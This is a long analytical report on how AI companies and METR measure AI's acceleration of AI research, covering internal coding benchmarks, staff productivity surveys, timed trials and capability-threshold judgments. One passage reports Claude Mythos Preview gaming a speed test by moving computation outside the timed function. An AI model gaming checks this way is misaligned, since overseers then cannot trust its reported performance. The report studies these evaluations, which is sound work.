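The study's findings closely parallel Anthropic's figure. After developers adopted agents that work alongside them, they wrote about 8.4 times as many lines of code but opened only 65% more pull requests and published only 20% more releases. An eightfold increase in lines of code can therefore accompany a small increase in finished software.

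This may not have happened at Anthropic, because the study mainly measures public projects and leaves out software that companies build for their own use, which includes most of the code that supports AI research. A fix that stops training runs from crashing is valuable even if nobody releases it as a product. Lines and pull requests also grew more evenly at the company that He and colleagues studied, by about 2.2 and 1.8 times, respectively, at April 2026 levels of use. Counting lines probably exaggerates the gain at Anthropic too, but these studies can't show by how much.

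### The quality of AI-written code

If AI's code is worse than the code it replaces, some of the extra code will be repairs. Anthropic says good code has to work, and another engineer has to be able to understand it and build on it. The company is confident that Claude's code meets the first requirement, because its staff correct Claude or take over from it less often than they did a year ago.

Anthropic is less sure about the quality of Claude's code. Many of its staff believe that Claude's code was worse than human-written code at Anthropic in late 2025 and roughly as good by mid-2026, but they don't all agree. In a highlighted sentence on the same page, Anthropic presents this as fact and leaves out the disagreement. It expects Claude's code to be better than people's within a year. The staff use Claude every day, so their opinions are informed, but Anthropic doesn't report a test in which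 engineers compared code without knowing who wrote it.

Anthropic now has Claude check every proposed code change before it can merge. In a test on past changes, the company found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its claude.ai website. This is good evidence that Claude can help with review, but weaker evidence of how well it writes code. Anthropic doesn't mention how often Claude raised false alarms.

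He and colleagues found from records of merged code that the share of pull requests undoing an earlier change fell slightly as AI use grew. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

Code quality may still be declining more slowly, because the measures miss faults that nobody has noticed yet and code that works but will be hard to change later. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed also fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review replaced much of the lost human review.

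With less human review, staff also find it harder to judge whether they could understand and build on the code. One Anthropic employee said that on days when everything breaks for no apparent reason, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

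## Whether agents can reproduce pull requests written by staff

OpenAI has tested whether agents can do its staff's programming by having them redo changes that employees had already made. This is a more direct test than measuring AI's share of a company's code, which doesn't show whether agents could do the programming that staff still do themselves. In April 2025, OpenAI's best model succeeded at fewer than half of these tasks. By September 2026, OpenAI had dropped the test because scores were getting too close to the maximum to be useful.

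Agents can therefore probably make most changes of this kind once a person has explained what to change. They have done much worse when they had to find out what was wrong themselves. OpenAI has cited both results as evidence that its models fall short of an experienced research engineer, although it hasn't reported how engineers would score on either test.

### How the test works

OpenAI called the test "OpenAI PRs" (pull requests). It said in its February 2025 system card for GPT-4.5 that the aim was to measure whether and when models can automate the job of an OpenAI research engineer. The agent receives the code as it was before an employee's change and a human-written description of the change. It edits the files using Python and a command line. A program then runs tests the agent has not seen, and the agent succeeds only if all of them pass.

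Suppose an engineer once fixed the program that feeds data to a training run, so that a run could restart after a crash without reading the same examples twice. The description would explain how the program should behave after a restart. The hidden tests might stop the program halfway, restart it and check for repeated examples. The agent doesn't have to copy the engineer's solution, but it gets no credit for a partial one, so it could get nine-tenths of every change right and still score zero.

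OpenAI's repositories are private, so a model is less likely to have seen the answers in training, but outsiders can't inspect the tasks. OpenAI ran the test without web browsing to keep its code from leaking onto the internet.

### Scores from 2025 and 2026

OpenAI (2025) gave exact scores for two models in April 2025, 44% for o3 and 39% for the smaller o4-mini. The written results in its other system cards mostly compare models with each other. OpenAI no longer uses either version of the test.

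| Date of system card | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | OpenAI PRs | Deep research scored 35 points higher than GPT-4.5 |
| April 2025 | OpenAI PRs | o3 scored 44% and o4-mini 39% |
| August 2025 | OpenAI PRs | GPT-5 (the "thinking" version) had the highest score |
| December 2025 | OpenAI PRs | GPT-5.2-Codex scored the same as GPT-5.2 Thinking |
| March 2026 | Monorepo-Bench | GPT-5.4 Thinking scored slightly higher than the comparison models |
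| Later in 2026 | Monorepo-Bench | GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than the comparison models |

OpenAI reported that deep research, its agent for long research tasks, beat GPT-4.5 by "35%". This probably means percentage points, as it does elsewhere in the same system card. If so, and if o3's 44% was a record two months later, deep research must have scored below 44% and GPT-4.5 must have passed fewer than one task in ten.

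OpenAI doesn't report how many pull requests the test contains, so readers can't tell how much of a small difference between two models' scores is due to chance. If the test had 100, chance would typically move a score near 44% by about 5 points, which is the gap between o3 and o4-mini.

A model's score also depends on how well it uses its tools. An earlier model, o3-mini, scored low, and OpenAI suspected this was because it followed instructions poorly and made mistakes in the format for using tools. Such a model may work out the right fix but fail to edit the code.

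OpenAI also found that its grading had been wrong on a minority of the tasks. It corrected this for o3-mini and later models, and estimated that the correction would have raised earlier models' scores by 1 to 5 points. The scores for GPT-4o and o1 are therefore probably too low, which makes the improvement from those models to o3 look slightly larger than it was.

In December, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) reported that GPT-5.2-Codex, a version specialized for programming, did no better on the test than GPT-5.2 Thinking. The specialized training may help more with the long projects OpenAI designed the model for, such as reorganizing a large program, than with separate, clearly described changes.

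By March 2026, OpenAI had replaced OpenAI PRs with a test called Monorepo-Bench. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the tasks come from a large internal repository and the procedure is the same as before. OpenAI doesn't say whether it reused any of the old tasks, so their scores don't form a continuous series. OpenAI had described OpenAI PRs as "real world ML research tasks", but it describes Monorepo-Bench as software engineering and research engineering. The new description is more accurate, because people had made the research decisions before the agent started.

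Monorepo-Bench was also short-lived. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, leaves it out and explains that it was becoming saturated, meaning that models were scoring too well for the test to distinguish a good one from a better one. OpenAI had already switched to a new set of tests when it launched GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra.

### What a pass or a failure leaves out

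The agent doesn't have to notice the problem, and it benefits from what the engineer learned while solving it, because whoever wrote the description could work from a finished change. In the earlier example, the engineer might have spent two days suspecting the network before discovering that the program was repeating examples, but the agent reads about the repeated examples in its first instruction. OpenAI says people also wrote "hints" for the tasks, but doesn't explain what these contain or when an agent receives them.

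The method also favors changes that automated tests can check quickly. If an engineer changes the mixture of data that a model learns from, the code could run perfectly and still produce a worse model, which the company would discover only after an expensive training run. The benchmark therefore probably contains few changes of this kind.

Colleagues would normally review a change before merging it, and they might object to code that passes every test. For instance, an agent could prevent repeated examples by keeping a copy of everything the program has read. This would work with the hundred examples in a test, but the program could run out of memory in a real training run. A high score therefore doesn't show whether staff would accept the agent's changes or how long they would need to review them.

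A good solution can fail hidden tests. If a test calls a function named "resume_data" and the agent has named it "restart_data", the test fails even if the function works. A fair task would give the name in the description.

OpenAI found flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark of 500 tasks from open-source software. People had already checked the tasks, partly to remove overly specific tests. In February 2026, OpenAI examined 138 tasks that GPT-5.2 kept failing and found flaws in 59.4% of them, according to Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is ‘contaminated’ by broken tests* (2026). In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required function names that the instructions didn't mention. In 18.8%, the tests checked for unrelated features.

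These tasks are not a random sample, because OpenAI chose the ones its model had failed. Still, 59.4% of 138 is about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. A perfect programmer who couldn't guess the hidden requirements might therefore score no more than about 84%. This means a test can become saturated well below 100%, once the only tasks left are ones that nobody could pass. OpenAI's internal tests may have fewer such flaws, but its grading correction shows that they had some errors.

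The audit also found a flaw that raises scores. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus and Gemini could reproduce some of the fixes exactly, which suggests that the fixes were in their training data. Models that scored about 70% on SWE-bench Verified scored about 23% on the public part of SWE-bench Pro, which draws on more varied code with restrictive licenses. Scores on this kind of test depend heavily on the choice of tasks, so a model that scores 44% on OpenAI's pull requests can't necessarily do 44% of the company's engineering work.

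### Problems that delayed OpenAI's projects

OpenAI-Proof Q&A tests diagnosis, which OpenAI PRs does not. It consists of 20 past problems that each delayed a major project at OpenAI by at least a day, and some affected the outcome of large training runs or launches. It is called "OpenAI-Proof" because each problem took an OpenAI team more than a day to solve. A model receives the code and records of what happened, such as logs, and has one attempt to explain the cause.

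Suppose a model improves steadily for a week of training and then starts to get worse. The fault could be in the latest batch of data, a change to the code or a single broken machine. The logs may show several oddities, most of them harmless. An agent investigating the decline has to discover the cause itself, such as a calculation that rounds its results too early. In a pull request test, the description might already identify the rounding problem, and the agent would only have to fix it.

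Models have done very badly at this. GPT-5 had the highest score, 2%, in OpenAI's August 2025 card, which also ranked it first on pull requests. GPT-5.2-Codex had the highest score in the March 2026 card, with 8.33%. Of the three models compared in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card, GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest, with 5.8%.

These differences are tiny because there are only 20 problems. A score of 2% is less than half a problem, so it must be an average over several attempts, and a score of 8.33% is fewer than two problems. The results don't show a steady improvement, and neither GPT-5.4 Thinking nor GPT-5.5 had the top score when it was new.

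Agents score much higher on pull requests than on OpenAI-Proof Q&A, partly because the pull request tasks tell them what to do and partly because of how OpenAI chose the problems. An ordinary pull request may have taken an engineer an hour, whereas OpenAI-Proof Q&A includes only problems that held up a whole team for at least a day. Selecting problems that experts struggled with makes models look weaker than they would on everyday tasks.

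OpenAI-Proof Q&A was also faulty. OpenAI dropped it after a review found that some of the problems were impossible to solve under the test conditions. OpenAI doesn't say how many, or why. One possible reason is that staff had found the cause by running a new experiment, and the files given to the model didn't include the results.

The flaw probably doesn't explain most of the low scores. If half of the 20 problems were impossible, the best model's score would rise from 8.33% to about 17% when counting only the solvable ones. It would reach 50% only if no more than three or four problems were solvable.

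### The tests that OpenAI uses now

The closest successor to both tests is the Internal Research Debugging Evaluation. It contains 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments that took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. It also includes six tasks in which a model has to rediscover an AI system's misbehavior or a badly designed training environment without being told what to look for. OpenAI considers debugging an early sign of broader research ability because bugs waste computing power and delay experiments.

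GPT-5.5 had a median score of 50.5% on this test, not significantly better than GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI also roughly estimated how long each bug would have taken an experienced researcher, and found that the model was less reliable on bugs that would have taken longer. That analysis counted any help that would have let the researcher make progress again as a success, even a partial explanation, so a model can pass and still leave a person with hours of work.

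In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05% on the debugging test, which corresponds to solving 32 of the 41 bugs. This is the best evidence in OpenAI's system cards that agents are getting better at diagnosis as well as at following a description. The rise from 2% on OpenAI-Proof Q&A in 2025 to 78% on the debugging test doesn't measure progress, because the debugging test's bugs are easier on the whole, and some took only hours to fix. In the GPT-5.5 card, which reports both tests, scores on the debugging test were already many times higher than on OpenAI-Proof Q&A.

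In another new test, KernelGen 1P, agents write and speed up kernels, the small programs that carry out basic calculations on OpenAI's own hardware. OpenAI says Astra does this well. The remaining tests use public material rather than OpenAI's internal code, and cover data science competitions, improving existing models with further training, and training a small language model more quickly. OpenAI now also reports how often agents succeed at the tasks staff currently give them, which include new problems as well as finished ones.

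### Whether the tests rule out a "High" model

Under OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement when it is equivalent to "a performant mid-career research engineer". OpenAI has used these tests to show that its models are below that level.

When OpenAI tested GPT-4.5, the company's policy put the pull request test in a category called "model autonomy", which also covered whether a model could acquire resources or copy itself out of OpenAI's control. OpenAI rated GPT-4.5 "Low" in that category. By the time it released o3 two months later, self-improvement had its own category.

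OpenAI decided that o3 did not reach the High capability level because it did well only on clearly specified tasks. The model correctly answered nearly all the coding questions from OpenAI's job interviews, which take about an hour. It passed 44% of the pull request tasks and scored 18% on reproducing published AI research. OpenAI noted that real machine learning research takes from a month to more than a year. Its conclusion was reasonable, because a model that struggled with changes someone had already described was very unlikely to handle whole projects.

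OpenAI later used almost identical wording to rule out the High threshold for GPT-5.2-Codex, GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5. Its reasoning works only if a capable mid-career engineer would do clearly better than the model on the same tests. OpenAI probably believes this, but it hasn't published engineers' scores on those tests.

OpenAI's staff solved all of the original problems, but they knew the code, could ask colleagues for help and could keep trying until something worked. Another engineer, working alone from a short description, would fail some of the pull requests. She might fail nearly all of the problems in OpenAI-Proof Q&A, because each one took a team more than a day and she would have only one attempt. A very low score on that test is therefore weak evidence that a model is worse than such an engineer.

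In biology, OpenAI had 19 scientists with PhDs answer questions about mistakes in laboratory procedures, and it uses the score of an expert near the top of the group, 54%, as a threshold for its models. The same approach could work for debugging, where Astra scored 78.05%. If mid-career engineers given the same files as the agents solved 60% of the 41 bugs, Astra would already be better than they are at this part of the job, but if they solved 95%, OpenAI would have good evidence that it isn't. OpenAI says Astra's score is below its "indicative threshold" for High, but it doesn't explain next to the result how it chose that threshold.

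OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound, because a model might do better with other instructions, more time or different tools. The scores can therefore show that a model has an ability, but a low score doesn't prove that it lacks one. To rule out that a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI also needs a reason to think that the model wouldn't reach it with a better setup.

When METR assessed GPT-5 in 2025, it asked OpenAI whether anyone there knew of techniques or internal tools that would make the model drastically better, and OpenAI said no. METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to make AI researchers more than ten times as fast, and that the same would probably hold for a slightly better model. This conclusion allowed for some error in the tests but relied partly on OpenAI's word. METR's question also differed from OpenAI's, since a model could match a mid-career engineer without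 making anyone ten times as fast.

OpenAI was very likely right about o3 and GPT-5, which were far from doing an engineer's whole job. It was probably right about GPT-5.5 too, but the evidence was weaker because the pull request test was close to its limit, OpenAI-Proof Q&A contained impossible problems, and the model was solving about half of the research bugs. Astra is even closer to the threshold, so a better setup or a small change to the threshold could alter the result.

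The threshold is also hard to apply to a model with uneven abilities. An agent might fix bugs faster than any engineer but keep choosing uninformative experiments. It wouldn't be equivalent to a mid-career engineer, but a company that ran a thousand copies of it under a few good researchers might progress faster than one that hired another hundred engineers.

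## How much faster staff say they work

In August 2025, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about 50% more productive. By March 2026, the median estimate on the company's research teams was about four times the output. The gains are probably real, but the surveys can't show whether the true figure in March was closer to four times or one and a half times.

People are often bad at judging how much time a tool saves them. In a 2025 experiment, experienced programmers thought AI had cut their working time by about 20%, when it had added 19%. Anthropic has also used staff surveys to argue that a model is not yet dangerous, and there the main worry is that staff are underestimating their speedup.

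### Anthropic's surveys from 2025 and 2026

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) surveyed 132 of the company's engineers and researchers in August 2025. On average, they said they used Claude in 59% of their work and were 50% more productive with it. Their average estimates for a year earlier were 28% of their work and a 20% productivity gain.

In Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, the questionnaire for the study, staff chose from ranges such as "I get 40-60% more done in the same time" instead of giving exact percentages. The top range was anything above 100%, and 14% of respondents chose it. The average therefore depends on the number used for that range. Counting those answers as 200% rather than 120% would raise the average by about 11 percentage points. People whom AI had slowed down had only one option, "I get less done than before", whether they had lost a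 tenth of their output or half.

The sample wasn't random either. About half the responses came from posts in the company's Slack channels. The rest came from direct messages to 207 people, 31% of whom replied. Employees with strong opinions about Claude were probably more likely to respond. Respondents also had to give their names, so they were telling their employer what they thought of its product. Anthropic acknowledges these problems and advises readers to treat the estimates with caution.

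Anthropic reports that merged pull requests per engineer per day rose by 67% when its engineering teams adopted Claude Code. This is roughly in line with the survey, and it doesn't depend on anyone's memory. But it has the usual weaknesses of counting pull requests, and it covers only engineering teams, while the survey also included researchers.

Two smaller surveys appeared in system cards. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, Anthropic asked 18 staff, most of them among its heaviest users of Claude Code. Their median estimate was a 100% gain, or twice the output, and their mean was 220%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, published in February, gives estimates from 16 staff that range from 30% to 700%. The median was again 100%, but the mean fell to 152%, according to a passage quoted in the comments on *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*,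 an essay published by Redwood Research.

The drop in the mean doesn't show that the newer model was less useful, because with so few people, one very high answer can change the result. If a person who answered 700% had answered 100% instead, the mean for Opus 4.6 would have been about 115%.

The March 2026 poll, which produced the median of about four, was much larger. Anthropic asked 130 people about Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time. It limited the question to projects they would have worked on anyway, to exclude work that people took on just because AI made it easy. Anthropic thinks the median is too high, partly because many respondents may not have considered their own biases or exactly what the question meant.

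| Date | Who answered | Model | Reported output compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | Mainly Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 | 1.5 times (mean) |
| November 2025 | 18 staff, mostly heavy users | Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 times (median), 3.2 times (mean) |
| February 2026 | 16 staff | Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 times (median), 2.5 times (mean) |
| March 2026 | 130 research staff | Claude Mythos Preview | About 4 times (median) |
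| By October 2026 | Users of the most capable internal model | Unreleased | About 12 times (mean) |

The last row comes from the informal polls and interviews in METR's November assessment. The rise from 1.5 to 12 is too large to dismiss as noise, but the figures are less precise than the table makes them look. The surveys covered different groups of people, and only some covered mainly heavy users or research staff.

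Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a much lower estimate in February 2026, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that coding models gave "maybe, I don't know, a 15-20% total factor speed up", up from about 5% six months before. The median answer from the 16 staff that month was 100%. Amodei was probably talking about the whole company's progress, which depends on computing power as well as staff, so he and his employees could both be right.

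### Why the question is hard to answer

Staff have to compare their real week with an imaginary one without AI. This gets harder the longer they use AI. Someone who last wrote code by hand five months ago may not remember how long it took, and the projects have changed since then.

Even someone with a perfect memory could honestly give two very different answers. For example, a researcher without AI might spend 20 hours a week writing code and 20 hours planning, reading and talking to colleagues. If agents make the coding ten times as fast, she can finish the same work in 22 hours. She could then say she is ten times as fast, counting only the coding, or about 1.8 times as fast, counting all her work.

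But she still works 40 hours. If she still spends half of them on code, she now produces code that would once have taken 200 hours, plus her usual 20 hours of other work. Without AI, all this would have taken 220 hours, which makes her 5.5 times as productive. Both answers are correct, but the second is higher because it counts a lot of code she would never have thought worth writing by hand.

Limiting the question to projects that staff would have done anyway only partly solves this. A researcher may work on the same project but run thirty versions of an experiment instead of three. Her answer might be better, but probably not ten times better.

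The Redwood Research essay therefore calls for companies to define what they mean by uplift. One possible definition is "serial labor acceleration", which compares the effect of AI with the effect of making employees faster at everything, including thinking and meetings. The fivefold acceleration of labor described earlier uses the same comparison. A fourfold acceleration in this sense is a much stronger claim than saying that staff would take four times as long to do their current tasks by hand.

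By this stricter definition, the author guessed that Mythos Preview made Anthropic's staff about 1.55 times as fast, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone. The author described the guess as "low confidence, low precision" and based it partly on conversations with employees. The author also thought that Anthropic employees who had considered the question carefully would put the figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. If the author came to believe the figure was 4, their median forecast for when AI can automate coding would drop from four years away to about 1.3.

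One reader suggested that staff might overestimate how much faster they work because, when they first get a new model, they think of the tasks it has made much faster, and only later notice how much of the week their other tasks take up. Another said a company can move people to whatever is now holding up the work. That is a good reason to expect the gains to grow after a few months, but it doesn't make the first estimates more accurate.

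One commenter asked whether any evidence could persuade a skeptic, since Anthropic could hardly prove a fourfold gain without revealing how it works. The question is fair, but the essay describes carefully collected opinions from staff, managers and leaders as currently one of the best ways to measure uplift, especially for models that outsiders can't use. It asks Anthropic to publish more details, such as the question asked and how long people spent answering it. Anthropic later published more about the March survey in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, and the author welcomed the added detail.

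#### Time, output and extra work

The August 2025 study separated time from output. For most kinds of task, staff said they spent slightly less time and produced considerably more. An engineer who went from fixing 10 bugs in 10 hours to fixing 18 in 9 hours would spend only 10% less time debugging but fix twice as many bugs per hour. Whether that makes her twice as useful depends on how much the extra eight fixes matter.

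People reported saving time on average, but while some saved a lot, others spent significantly more time on tasks when they used Claude. They had to clean up its code or work harder to understand code they hadn't written. A few spent longer for better reasons, such as testing more thoroughly or sticking with a problem they would once have abandoned. Anthropic couldn't tell what people did with the time they saved.

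Staff also estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have been done without Claude. Their examples included interactive dashboards, documentation, and experiments that would have taken too long by hand. This extra work could account for nearly half of the reported 50% gain. If a person produces 100 units of work without AI, the survey's averages imply that she now produces 150, and that Claude helps with about 89 of them. About 24 of those 89 would not have been done without Claude. Subtracting them from the 150 leaves 126, a gain of 26% in work that somebody would have done eventually.

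This calculation is rough because it combines averages from different questions. The extra work can also be valuable. One researcher described running many copies of Claude to explore different approaches at once, which could produce a discovery that a single careful attempt would have missed.

METR surveyed technical workers from February to April 2026 and asked about value in three ways. It also asked how they divided their working time, how much they spent on AI tools, and how much they would need to be paid to give the tools up. If a worker says that AI doubles the value of her work but that she would give it up for $20 a month, at least one of her answers must be wrong.

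OpenAI similarly asked its researchers how much computing power or headcount they would trade for three months with their agents. People may find it easier to compare two things they know than to estimate a multiple. But the trade is hypothetical, and a researcher who says she would give up two colleagues to keep her agents knows she won't have to.

### What timed experiments found

In 2025, METR tested developers' beliefs directly in a trial described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks they wanted to do on those projects, such as fixing bugs and adding features. A typical task took around two hours.

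The researchers then decided at random whether the developer could use AI for each task. Otherwise, developers might have saved AI for the easy tasks, which would make it look faster than it is. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, an AI code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. All developers recorded their screens and reported how long each task took.

Tasks took the developers 19% longer when they could use AI. Before starting, they had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had reduced it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted a reduction of almost 40%. The developers accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions and spent time writing instructions, waiting for answers and checking them.

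The study's 95% confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39% extra time, and the developers knew their projects so well that they had little to learn from AI. Anthropic similarly noted, in discussing its August survey, that the conditions METR linked to the slowdown, such as large codebases and a lot of unwritten knowledge, closely matched those of the work its staff said they kept for themselves. Anthropic suggested that its employees may have learned which tasks to delegate.

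That could explain why Anthropic's staff gained more, but not why METR's developers misjudged their own speed. The developers could also choose not to use AI on tasks where it was allowed, so they could have stopped using it if they had known when it was slowing them down.

A Google trial the year before had more encouraging results. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 of the company's engineers the same realistic programming task and randomly chose who could use AI features such as code completion. They estimated that AI cut the time spent on the task by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. Engineers who normally spent more hours a day on code seemed to gain more.

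The two results are compatible. Google's engineers all did one assigned task inside their employer's own systems, whereas METR's developers chose tasks on projects they had known for years. AI may help more with unfamiliar code, because the person has more to look up. Neither trial provides much evidence about the agents of 2026, because Google tested tools that mostly completed or edited code as a person worked, and METR tested models from early 2025.

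METR began a larger follow-up in August 2025, with more than 800 tasks. Returning developers took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, whereas the first study had found that AI slowed developers down. Neither new result was precise enough to rule out AI having no effect.

METR then had to change the design because many developers were unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR had also cut developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made them less willing to work without it. If a developer submits seven ordinary tasks and withholds the three that an agent could finish in minutes, the trial will miss most of what she gains from AI.

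Agents also made the work harder to time. If a developer starts one agent on a task, starts a second on something else and then answers her email, it isn't clear how many of those minutes belong to the first task. METR's later eight-hour pilot avoided some of these problems because nobody in it had to work without AI.

The 2025 trial remains relevant for the gap it found between what people believed and what the researchers measured, though the tools have changed too much for its 19% slowdown to carry over. METR (2026) still cites the trial as a reason to doubt that people can accurately answer survey questions about AI's effect on their work.

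The 2025 gap is not a sound basis for correcting the 2026 figures. The developers in METR's trial thought that a task that would take 100 minutes without AI took them 80 minutes with it, when it took 119. They were therefore off by a factor of about 1.5, or by 39 minutes in every 100. A researcher who says AI makes her four times as fast believes that a 100-minute task takes her 25 minutes. Multiplying that by 1.5 gives about 37 minutes, which would make her 2.7 times as fast. Adding 39 minutes gives 64, which would make her only 1.6 times as fast. The trial gives no reason to prefer either correction, and people's judgment may have improved or worsened since then.

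### Whether a model could replace a junior researcher

By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was doing so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous research that they couldn't show it was safe. The company relied mainly on the survey of 16 staff to argue that the model couldn't automate research. The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could, within three months, become a "drop-in" replacement for an L4, an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Staff could assume modest improvements to the tools and software around the model.

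Anthropic reported that none of the 16 participants thought it met this threshold. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which Anthropic had the right to veto, explains why this was weak evidence. The lowest answer that staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 1% and someone who thought it was 45% would have given the same answer. If all 16 had thought the chance was 45%, Anthropic could still have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold.

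The wording also encouraged low answers. The survey's title included "ASL 4", the AI Safety Level at which Anthropic's policy called for stronger safeguards, and its first line stated that the survey would help rule that level "out or in". The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Employees could easily take this as a hint about the expected answer, and they might also know that a high answer could delay a release.

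Five of the 16 at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question again. METR says it would be accurate to report that, after these conversations, 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not directly answer.

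Checking unclear answers is reasonable, but Anthropic checked only the ones that suggested higher risk. It would therefore have corrected misreadings that raised people's answers but not those that lowered them. METR saw summaries of the follow-up conversations and found no sign of strong pressure. It considered the follow-ups, the framing and the small sample minor issues. The wide range of the lowest answer and the doubt about whether staff can judge such things at all were significant issues.

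METR was especially skeptical that people who hadn't used a model for long could predict how much better it would do with more work on the tools around it. An engineer may know that the model failed at a task this week without knowing that better instructions would have fixed the problem.

Staff agreed less about the next model, Mythos Preview. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* reports that one of 18 people surveyed thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher. In a later, extended survey, most people still didn't expect it to become a full replacement within three months. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, says respondents thought it would probably manage well-defined week-long tasks, and gave it almost even odds on week-long tasks with unclear goals. He also notes that they expected it to do far more within three months than they thought it could do already.

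In June 2026, Anthropic described its next model, Mythos 5, as "well below the capability level of our human engineers" in AI research, and said that METR's tests supported this. SiliconANGLE reported that by August the company was "less confident" that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its progress.

In the Opus 4.6 survey, the same 16 people estimated, at the median, that the model doubled their output and, after the follow-ups, didn't report that it was likely to replace a junior colleague. Enthusiasm for the product could have raised their first answer, and the framing could have lowered the second. A company could then overstate how much its agents help and understate what they can do.

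Both answers could also be accurate. An agent might write an experiment in ten minutes and then misread the result. A researcher who catches the mistake might get twice as much done with the agent, even though it can't do the job without her. More than half of the staff in the August 2025 study said they could fully delegate no more than 20% of their work to Claude, despite reporting large gains. A survey about replacement can therefore miss most of the speedup that AI brings before it can replace anyone.

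METR recommends asking more people, using neutral wording, and recording how long each person has used the model. It also suggests adding an answer such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting staff give any percentage. With percentages, Anthropic could see whether its staff's estimates had risen from 5% for one model to 40% for the next, which would both have been the same answer to its February question.

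## Tests in which companies set agents and staff the same research problem

Anthropic has also compared agents and people by giving both the same research problems. Agents did far better at making training code run faster, getting a weak model to supervise a stronger one, and correcting bad behavior in small models. They did worse at choosing the next step in a research project, at least when the researcher had chosen well.

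The size of these leads is hard to interpret because agents and people rarely worked under the same conditions. Agents could often test a hundred or more ideas and get a score for each, while some of the people had to submit a single idea without testing it. In one comparison, the people weren't Anthropic staff. OpenAI's debugging test is close to a direct contest because its staff had once fixed the same bugs, but the staff worked under much easier conditions.

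### Speeding up training code

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude repeatedly rewrites, runs and times the code. The final version must pass the same correctness checks as the original. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview lists the averages for later models.

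| Who sped up the code | Average speedup | Time left of a one-hour run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | About 3 times | 20 minutes |
| Skilled person, in four to eight hours | 4 times | 15 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.5 times | 3 minutes 38 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34 times | 1 minute 46 seconds |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 51.9 times | 1 minute 9 seconds |

The last column is an illustration of how the multiple can make late gains look bigger than they are. Going from a 34-times speedup to a 52-times speedup saves another 37 seconds of the original hour. The multiple matters more to a company that repeats the run many times, because it can now do 52 runs in the time one used to take.

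The speedup also depends on how slow the starting code was. Suppose a script takes 60 minutes and wastes 50 of them reloading the same data. An agent that fixes the loading and halves the remaining 10 minutes makes the script 12 times as fast. If an engineer had fixed the loading before the test, the agent could have produced the same final script, but it would have been only twice as fast as the starting one.

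Anthropic warns against reading the result as a real-world training speedup. Engineers have presumably already removed most of the obvious waste from the code that trains the company's large models, so an agent would have less to improve there. Anthropic considers the comparison between models more informative, since every model gets the same task.

The comparison with people is weaker, because 4 times isn't the most a person could achieve. On another task in the same system card, speeding up kernels, Anthropic treats a speedup of 4 times as equal to one hour of a person's work, 200 times as eight hours, and 300 times as forty. By these estimates, a person makes most of the progress between the first hour and the eighth. If work on the training script went the same way, someone with another day might get far beyond 4 times. Mythos Preview clearly did better than a person would in four to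 eight hours, but that doesn't mean it is 13 times as good as a person.

In some runs, Mythos Preview also cheated by moving the real computation into a function that the timer didn't cover, so the timed code only looked up the answer. Anthropic excluded these runs from the averages.

In the same system card, Anthropic describes a biology contest with a much better human baseline, although the people weren't its staff. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, had given 57 specialists a small set of measurements and two to three hours to predict how well other RNA sequences would work and to design better ones. Mythos Preview had two hours of tool use and made eight attempts. On average, it outperformed three quarters of the people on both parts of the task and 90% of them on prediction, but the best person beat its average on both. With 57 human scores, readers can see where the model ranks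 among specialists, which they couldn't do with a single threshold.

### Getting a weak model to supervise a stronger one

If AI models become more capable than people, people will have to supervise models whose work they can't fully check. Researchers study a small version of this problem by using a weak model in place of the people. In Anthropic's contest, the weak model labeled which of two chat responses people would prefer, and made many mistakes. The task was to train a stronger model on these labels so that it outperformed the weak model.

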